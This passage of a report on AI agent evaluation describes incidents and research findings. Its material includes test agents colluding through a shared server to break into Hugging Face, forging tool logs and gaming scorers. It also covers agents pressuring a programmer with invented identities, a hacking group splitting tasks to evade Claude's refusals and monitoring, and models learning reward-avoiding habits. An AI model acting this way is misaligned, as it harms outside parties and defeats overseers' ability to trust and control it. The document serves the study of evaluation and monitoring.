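Finally, a multiple-choice answer is finished in one step, whereas an agent with tools can do damage at any of several steps before another agent objects. None of these studies ran the same models on the same tasks with a critic in one condition and specialists in another, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. If the airline adds a second model call that reads the customer's whole message and checks a written reply, the critic result is a reasonable guide. It is a much weaker guide for an assistant that divides the work of a refund among agents with separate tools.

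## Incident reports and surveys of published tests

In the experiments on groups of agents, researchers connected the agents on purpose. The best-documented failure of the assumption that test runs are isolated occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in separate runs found a way to contact one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

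### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. But the agents could all install software packages from a shared server, and they discovered they could leave messages there.

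In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events of July 7 to 13 from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and they took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report cover a longer period.

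| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | In a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too | A team noticed an agent using this message board |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and let it continue |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity crashed the server | Staff rebuilt it, which erased the board, and restarted the tests |
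| July 8 | Agents created a new board | |
| July 10–13 | Agents found exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys, then broke into its servers | |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the tests, connected the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

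About 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board (if there were 20,000, 6% did). But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the attack stage joined the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's research paper and inferred that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They were looking for details of the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version did not check this, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

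### Safeguards and records

ExploitGym is a capability test, so OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards. In its first public statement, OpenAI described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". The models also ran without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

General security tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. The monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations, although they covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Better monitoring also would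 not have fixed a communication failure. The June responders had already linked the activity to an improvised message board, but the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not learn of its significance.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had faked the recorded output of tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. These were all small, obvious trials of the technique. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read different logs from the investigators. Either way, an evaluator who relies on transcripts needs a copy that the agent can't change.

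Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught the copies making errors and uncritically taking the agents' side. The main counts come from fairly simple searches and seem reliable, but the account of what motivated particular agents is less certain.

### Runs that build on other runs

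The first agent on the new board judged its task impossible. After about ten hours it met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave that agent all its notes. The second agent's attempt was nominally separate but in practice continued the first, so the second agent's budget understated the work behind any result it might have produced.

Other agents gave up their own chances of success to gather information for the rest. Recruiter agents looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own runs. An evaluator would have recorded those runs as failures and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

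According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents built on one internal model found material that earlier agents, built on a different model, had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. If evaluators had been comparing the two models, this material would have given the second model an advantage.

Runs can also influence one another when they share nothing except the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs, using seven models, of a hacking challenge on simulated company networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Anderson identifies the agents that coordinated across runs as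 copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The Mythos 5 figure is hard to interpret because some of those nine runs may have gone wrong partly as a result of what an earlier one left behind.

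### How many observations are 1,000 runs?

Survey statisticians have a similar problem. If they interview 50 people in each of 20 villages, neighbours tend to give similar answers, so the 1,000 interviews contain less information than interviews with 1,000 people picked at random from the whole country. The design effect measures the loss:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of observations in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. ρ is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

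Suppose evaluators carry out 1,000 runs, 50 on each of 20 servers, and score 5% of the runs as unsafe. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 1,000 runs give as much information as about 169 independent ones. The 95% margin of error grows from 1.4 percentage points to 3.3.

If all 1,000 runs share one server, the same correlation gives a design effect of 100.9, so the runs provide about as much information as ten independent runs. Evaluators could not detect this from the scores alone, because they need several groups to estimate ρ. The usual calculation would still give a margin of error of 1.4 points.

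The formula treats every pair of runs in a group as equally correlated, which is only roughly right for a message board where a few early agents influenced hundreds of later ones. The correlation of 0.1 is also invented, and the real one could be much higher. In the OpenAI incident, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to more than 90%. The 700 attackers are therefore probably closer to one piece of evidence than to 700 about how readily these models attack outsiders.

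Contact between runs can also change the average score, and the design effect doesn't correct for that. Once one agent had shared the method for producing flags, every agent that read the message could have passed a task without knowing how to solve it. Discarding most of the runs or widening the margin of error would not correct the score.

### Cheating without contact

An agent can invalidate its own test result without any influence from other runs. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports on a search of past test transcripts at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

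| Benchmark | What agents did | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks inside the code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

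These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases. Most of them may be negligible in a broad comparison of models, but the last one could matter a great deal. The percentages are shares of all runs, so if agents passed 20% of their runs on CVE-Bench, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of the passes.

Evaluators can't fix this by adding runs, because every run has the same loophole. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the error at least tends to be on the cautious side, because it makes a model look better at hacking than it is. But it could lead evaluators to rank a weak hacker that cheats above a stronger one that doesn't. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing the loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt and reading the transcripts. Clear rules would probably not have been enough in July, when OpenAI told agents to use only the intended weakness and many spent days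 looking for a way around that rule.

### What incidents can show

One incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible. After July 2026, an evaluator can't assume that runs are separate just because each agent has its own sandbox. Estimating how often the failure occurs requires a count of all the runs in which it could have occurred.

Anthropic has published one of the few counts of this kind. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real outside system, or about one for every 47,000 transcripts. AISI found forbidden actions in one run out of 12. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, partly because AISI counted failed attempts and milder actions, and partly because its tasks, models and permissions were different, so averaging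 the rates would make no sense.

Anthropic's count was also incomplete. Its automated search had missed some transcripts, and when staff checked those in August, they found a fourth incident from January. Broadly similar problems have occurred outside hacking tests. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation of alignment.

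The July incident also cannot show that architecture alone caused the harm. The shared server made contact possible, but other conditions gave the agents reasons to use it. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other tasks. Agents with very large reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. About 95% of the agents involved used an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Some of that training took place during the weeks when the first message board was active.

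Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to run the same solvable and unsolvable tasks with and without a shared server.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt of a production system. If that holds up, tests in the July configuration greatly overstated the danger from the product in this respect. The usual worry is the opposite, that testing a bare model will miss problems in the finished system. The result is preliminary, though, and the ratio alone isn't enough to work out how often the production version still compromises infrastructure.

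In an earlier incident, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude, a product in ordinary use, for espionage. As Anderson recounts, the group had Claude break the operation into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. This got past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The group chose this architecture because it evaded safeguards, so the incident is better evidence that architecture mattered, but it doesn't show how much more the group achieved than it would have with a single agent.

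### What developers publish about their agents

The public hears about incidents only when somebody notices and reports them. Surveys of published documents provide more systematic evidence, but they cover only the tests that developers disclose, which may be fewer than the tests they run.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough survey of agent products. It covers 30 widely used or commercially important agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat products with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. It includes only public information about each agent itself, so safety tests of the underlying model are excluded.

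Only four of the 30 agents in the index had their own system card (a developer's published report on how it tested a system): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The figure is four in two places in the index's main findings, but two in one of its case studies.) Five agents came with results from the developer's own safety tests, and three had documented testing by outsiders. Nine had reported scores on capability benchmarks. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank.

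The gaps were largest for products furthest from the company that trained the model. Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries for business platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets companies build agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but gives no method or results. HubSpot's customers can't inspect the model. An airline's booking assistant built on a platform like this would not appear in the index, which leaves out agents made for a single field.

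The figures are almost a year old. The AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition in mid-2026, and more developers may have published results since that summer's incidents.

A blank entry doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues used "None found" when they saw no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. A company might keep results private to avoid helping attackers, or share them only with customers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments. That is weak evidence that there was little to add, since companies ignore researchers for many reasons.

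### Tests of several agents

System cards contain even less about groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found only two exceptions: some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. The claim predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't cover their system cards and can't be taken as a description of current practice.

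In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude models lied to competitors, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds, which suggests what the missing tests might find. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

System cards also understate how much testing developers do. Anthropic published its experiments on rival agents and price-fixing in a separate article, so a survey of system cards would miss them. OpenAI trains models to work in groups and presumably measures how well they do it. Anderson concludes from the cards that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do, but the cards aren't enough evidence for that. Whether unpublished tests exist hardly matters to the airline, because it can't rely on results it can't see. It matters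 more to a regulator, who has to decide whether to require new tests or only the publication of existing ones.

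## Change records: systems that differ from the version tested

A published test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test. A month later, an airline's assistant may have new weights or new notes on customers. A different model may answer some of its messages, or the same weights may run differently on other servers. Companies have documented each of these changes, mostly after something went wrong.

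### New weights under an old name

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

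The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday, staff could see the problem, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" was used for the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a revised prompt.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Requiring a new test after every weight update would therefore not have been enough to prevent this failure.

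The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Notes that build up

OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Each of the airline's customers has different notes, so each uses a slightly different configuration. The results of a test with an empty memory apply only to a customer's first conversation.

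Storage that nobody intended as memory can matter even more. If evaluators had tested OpenAI's July 2026 agents on a package server cleared of what earlier agents had left there, they might well have concluded that the agents couldn't regain administrator access.

### A different model answers

Since the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT has used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI said at the launch that it would keep training the router on signals such as when users switch models. The system's mix of answers can therefore change while both models stay the same. Suppose a fast model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests and a slower one to 1%. If the router splits requests evenly, the system's rate is 3%, but if it sends 80% to the fast model, the rate is 4.2%.

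A company that hosts models can also redirect requests from one model to another. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected a change from the outside and matched it to an entry in Together's public changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one.

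### The same weights on different servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced this to three separate infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

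*Model output quality* (2025), a record on Anthropic's status page, shows that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place by September 12, and closed the incident five days later. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). These accounts describe poor answers and don't report that Claude became more willing to do harm, although an agent that writes broken code can also write a broken payment request.

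Some changes to how a model is served are routine. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report detecting a change at Parasail, a hosting company, in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware provider. Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety validation may no longer apply after a silent change.

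### Products that retrain on live use

Some companies now update weights so often that no fixed version lasts long enough for a lengthy test. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, the coding agent in its code editor. Cursor collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and can release a new version as often as every five hours. An earlier Cursor product, which suggests code as people type, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

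Before each Composer release, Cursor runs the new version on a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to check that it is not significantly worse than the previous one. Jackson and colleagues mention no separate safety test. If each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses can add up. At one release every five hours, Cursor could ship about 33 versions a week. If each lost 0.2 percentage points on some measure, too little to detect, the total loss would be more than six points. Also comparing every version with one fixed baseline would catch the accumulated loss.

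Live training has already taught Composer two bad habits. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a negative reward. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the second habit when monitoring showed a fall in the share of responses with edits. A safety test that rewarded caution might have scored that version as an improvement.

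Shopify, which runs software for online shops, retrains an agent every day. The agent answers merchants' questions by writing and running database queries, and handles up to 2,000 requests a minute. Shopify estimates that the agent costs about $1 million a year to run, compared with $27 million for a frontier model, so other companies have a strong incentive to copy the method.

A language model judges the agent's conversations for completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Shopify first calibrates this judge against human experts, then deliberately makes one behaviour worse and checks that the matching score falls. This is a good test that many safety benchmarks could use. But the judge also supplies the training reward, so an agent that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would get better scores. Shopify recommends human annotation of randomly sampled conversations for calibration,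 which could also reveal this problem if Shopify repeated it after each update.

### Is this still the same model?

An outsider can't inspect the weights behind an endpoint, the address where a company serves a model, to check whether the model has changed. Comparing answers to a repeated question is also unreliable, because models usually choose words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, answers can vary with how many other requests the server is processing.

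Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers. They send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the weights, and measure how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two:

distance = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

E means an average, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, *z* and *z*′ are answers from the endpoint, and *k* is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 30% of positions on average, as do two from the endpoint, but answers from different sources match at only 22%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. To check whether chance could explain this, the test can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance. If very few shuffles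 produce a distance of 0.16 or more, the sources probably differ.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected known alterations, such as quantisation, with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published. One was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but Together did not see the study before its release.)

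The test is less reliable in some other conditions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's chance of detecting the change was below 20% for smaller quantised models, and usually near 5%. Differences in serving software could also produce false results.

Changes that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. If a randomly chosen fraction *q* of requests goes to another model, the distance is multiplied by *q*². Anthropic's fault affected 16% of requests at its peak. A fault of that size would reduce the distance to 0.16², or about 2.6%, of its value when every request is affected, and the test would need roughly 40 times as many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses the case where a company deliberately substitutes another model on only some requests to avoid detection.

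### Cheaper tests and what they found

Newer tests are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. At GPT-4.1 prices, testing one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The newer test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs these probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, disclose them.

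Monitoring over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The later method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of an answer. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the ratio between the probabilities of the top two tokens is

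*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub> = exp((*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)/*T*)

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are their scores and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If the scores are tied, each token appears about half the time at any temperature. If a change to the model separates them by just 0.01 and *T* is 0.001, the ratio becomes *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000 to 1, so one token nearly disappears. The method searches for prompts with such ties and keeps asking them. Three answers to a tied prompt will all agree by luck a quarter of the time, so it uses several prompts and looks for changes that last for days.

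Unofficial resellers of model access can cause bigger problems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resellers that offer well-known models without regional restrictions. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. In their tests of three resellers, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Scores for harmful output ranged from below the official level to nearly double it. Anyone who ran a safety test through these resellers could have published a result about the wrong model.

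| Study | Comparison | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | With published weights, 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | With itself, over four months | 189 | 29 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | With itself, over 23 days | 53 | 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Resellers with known models | 24 | 11 |

Together, these proportions make it unsafe to assume that a model's name identifies a fixed system, especially when someone other than its developer hosts it. They aren't estimates of one common rate, though, because the studies used different endpoints and tested for different things.

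An alarm doesn't show that a system has become less safe, since a harmless change of hardware can trigger one. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and differences in coding accuracy (*R*² = 0.39). A lack of alarms is also limited evidence, because prompting the system with the letter "x" would not reveal that a router now sends difficult refund requests to a smaller model, or that the assistant has stored misleading notes about a customer. The airline could use such a test to decide when to repeat its safety tests, but not to replace them.

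### When a change counts in law

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check before release, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment don't count.

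A company could therefore plan to retrain a hiring agent every month on new applications, within stated limits. Letting the agent reject applicants by email without human review would be more likely to count as a substantial modification if the original assessment had not covered it. If a hosting company replaced the model without telling the agent's provider, the change would be unplanned, but the provider might not know there was anything to assess.

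For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead address when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that means more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Few companies would use that much compute for fine-tuning.

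The guideline sensibly keeps small companies from taking on a large developer's duties because of a minor adjustment, but it would be a poor test of whether behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Chauvin and colleagues, found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. Changes to memory, routing and serving software use no training compute.

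### A medical change plan, step by step

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for planned changes to medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again each time. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks.

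Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags possible brain bleeds on hospital scans. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the weights on scans from more hospitals, but not to change the type of scan, the patients or the purpose. Software that also looked for tumours would fall outside the plan.

For the test, the manufacturer sets aside 400 scans with confirmed bleeds, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The current version finds 368 of them, or 92%. The acceptance limit is that the 95% confidence interval for the change in this rate must lie entirely above −2 percentage points. (A real plan would also limit false alarms and check results for different groups of patients.)

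The new version finds 372 bleeds. It catches 14 that the old version missed and misses 10 that the old version caught, so the detection rate rises by 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +3.4, and the update passes. If it had gained 24 and lost 20, the total would still be 372, but more individual results would have changed. That would widen the interval to between −2.2 and +4.2, and the update would fail.

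The manufacturer then releases the update to three hospitals, where radiologists still read every scan. If the software misses more than 10% of the bleeds the radiologists find in the first month, the three hospitals return to the previous version. Otherwise, the remaining hospitals receive the update.

### Why agents fit such plans poorly

The scan software has one purpose, and experts can usually agree on whether a scan shows a bleed. A general-purpose agent might book flights, summarise contracts and edit spreadsheets. Its developer can't list in advance every change customers will make to its tools and prompts, and many of its tasks have no agreed correct answer. A plan could cover a few measurable behaviours, such as unauthorised payments, but it would miss problems it didn't measure, as a plan without a sycophancy measure would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

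The manufacturer in the example decides when the weights change, but the airline, like Reynolds's law firm, relies on its suppliers to report changes unless it can detect them itself.

Frequent updates also weaken the acceptance limit. At the limit used for the scan software, a version that is exactly 2 points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If Cursor used such a limit and tested 33 versions of that quality in a week, the chance of at least one passing would be about 57%, assuming independent errors. Reusing the same test items would create another problem, because developers would gradually learn which changes raise scores on them.

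Rollback is less complete for an agent than for software that only flags scans. Restoring the old weights doesn't recover a payment or remove the notes the faulty version wrote into memory, which the old model may then read. The old version may also be unavailable, as Together AI's customers found when the company redirected the Mistral model.

Narrow agents are a better fit. Shopify's query agent has one main task, the company controls its weights and scaffold, and staff can check many of its answers against the shop's records. Shopify already has a defined set of quality scores and a daily update cycle, but its description gives no acceptance limit or rollback rule.

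## Test designs meant to survive a change of architecture

When a predetermined change control plan doesn't fit, evaluators can try to design tests that depend less on the system's architecture. Each design below removes one assumption but adds another, so it is an improvement only if the new assumption is easier to check.

### Scoring outcomes

In an outcome-based test, evaluators build a copy of the system's surroundings, let the agent work in it, and then check records that the agent doesn't control. For the airline, this could mean a database of invented passengers and a dummy payment server. After each refund request, a script compares the payments received with those due. The same script works for a single model or a team of agents, whether they reason in English or in lists of numbers, so the test doesn't depend on harm showing up in text.

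*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for coding agents. In its example, an agent installs a software package that secretly sends out passwords. The transcript may show only an ordinary install command and a success message, but the receiving server's log shows that the passwords arrived. The benchmark has 212 risk tasks and uses programs rather than a language model to determine whether harm occurred.

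Feng and colleagues separate safety from incompetence by pairing each risk task with a harmless task that needs the same skills. They score safety on a risk task only if the agent completes its harmless counterpart. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 92.0% of the harmless tasks and still caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risk tasks. The researchers aimed for tasks on which a small trial model would cause harm, so the 20.9% figure doesn't estimate how often the agent causes harm in ordinary work.

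Outcome tests need separate checks for success and safety. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took desktop tasks that an agent could already complete and added hazards to the computer, such as decoy files, without changing the instructions. The agent finished all 45 modified tasks but violated a safety condition in 17 of them (37.8%), which a success check alone would have missed.

The main new assumption is that evaluators thought of the relevant harms in advance. A script that checks for leaked passwords won't detect a deleted backup. The records also have to be trustworthy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may target the check itself, for instance by changing the object that evaluators measure. It recommends fixing the objective, the action log and the source of each measurement before the run starts, wherever possible. This seems wise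 given that OpenAI's agents forged recorded tool output in July 2026.

When the records don't settle what happened, *BLINDSPOT* (2026) sensibly ranks a verified change in the environment above anything the agent wrote. Language models judge only the questions that remain, and people review the disputed ones.

### Treating the agent as a sealed unit

A sealed-unit test sends tasks to the whole agent through a common interface and doesn't depend on what is inside the agent. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an agent needs only one function, which accepts a task and returns responses. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBeats*, turn the benchmark into an agent as well. A judge agent assigns tasks through A2A, a protocol for agents to communicate, and provides tools through MCP, a protocol that lets a model discover and call them.

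A shared interface between agents and benchmarks saves work. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard for packaging benchmarks, counts more than 300 benchmarks for agents. Connecting 20 agents to 300 benchmarks could take 6,000 adapters if each pair needs its own, but it takes 320 with a shared interface. *A²E* (2026) uses a similar shared protocol inside an auditing tool.

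In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026), an assessor agent sent 203 logic problems to an agent that reasoned in prose and to another that wrote programs for a logic solver. It scored both despite their different methods, at 73.9% and 86.7% respectively. It also recorded timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers, whereas a single accuracy figure would have combined them.

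Liu and colleagues ran a five-month competition that drew 298 judge agents and 467 agents to be tested. The number of entries is good evidence that many designs can use the interface, but it would leave out any agents that couldn't connect to it. In a separate study of coding agents, the team's results agreed with the public record.

Sealed-unit testing avoids assuming that one model answers, but common interfaces build in other assumptions. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) criticized evaluation scripts for assuming designs that some agents don't have. Lacoste and colleagues give a more recent example: a traditional interface makes the agent wait for each action to finish, which doesn't suit an agent that runs several searches at once. They concede that their own design choices could reasonably be disputed, but argue that the field needs some standard.

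That is a fair reply when the aim is to compare many agents, but a poor fit is more serious in a safety test. If the airline's memory store or refund checker doesn't fit the interface and an engineer removes it for the test, the sealed unit is no longer the product. Evaluators should report any parts they left out.

Another objection to neutral tests is that they make failures harder to diagnose. If the assistant pays the wrong refund, a test that checks only the outcome doesn't show whether the router, a missing fare rule or the payment agent caused the error. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan acknowledge that failures in whole tasks are hard to diagnose without the individual decisions that led to them. Evaluators can largely solve this by recording the steps without scoring them. Feng and colleagues leave each agent's own tools and prompts in place but route its calls to the model through a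 proxy, which records every exchange. Evaluators can then score only the outcome, while engineers use the recorded exchanges to look for the cause of a failure. If evaluators can't intercept a closed product's model calls, they may get only the outcome.

### Publishing the configuration with the score

A company that knows its own system can test exactly what its customers use and describe that system beside the score. This removes the assumption that a score belongs to a set of weights. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific agents, labels results by whether the agent's code and weights are public and which tools it used. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a fuller package with exact versions of the environment and tasks, complete logs and a declaration of the conditions tested.

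A label that names only the model and scaffold can leave out the setting that matters most. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on four scientific tasks. They varied the information in its prompt, how it reasoned, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, its time limit and the size of its model. The information in the prompt had a larger effect than any other setting, including model size and time limit.

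Wiedmann and colleagues also found that about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of runs with each score. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* draws on a study that ran every task five times.

The new assumptions are that the description is complete and that the product still matches it. A company worried about copying or attacks could publish a short description and give an auditor the full one.

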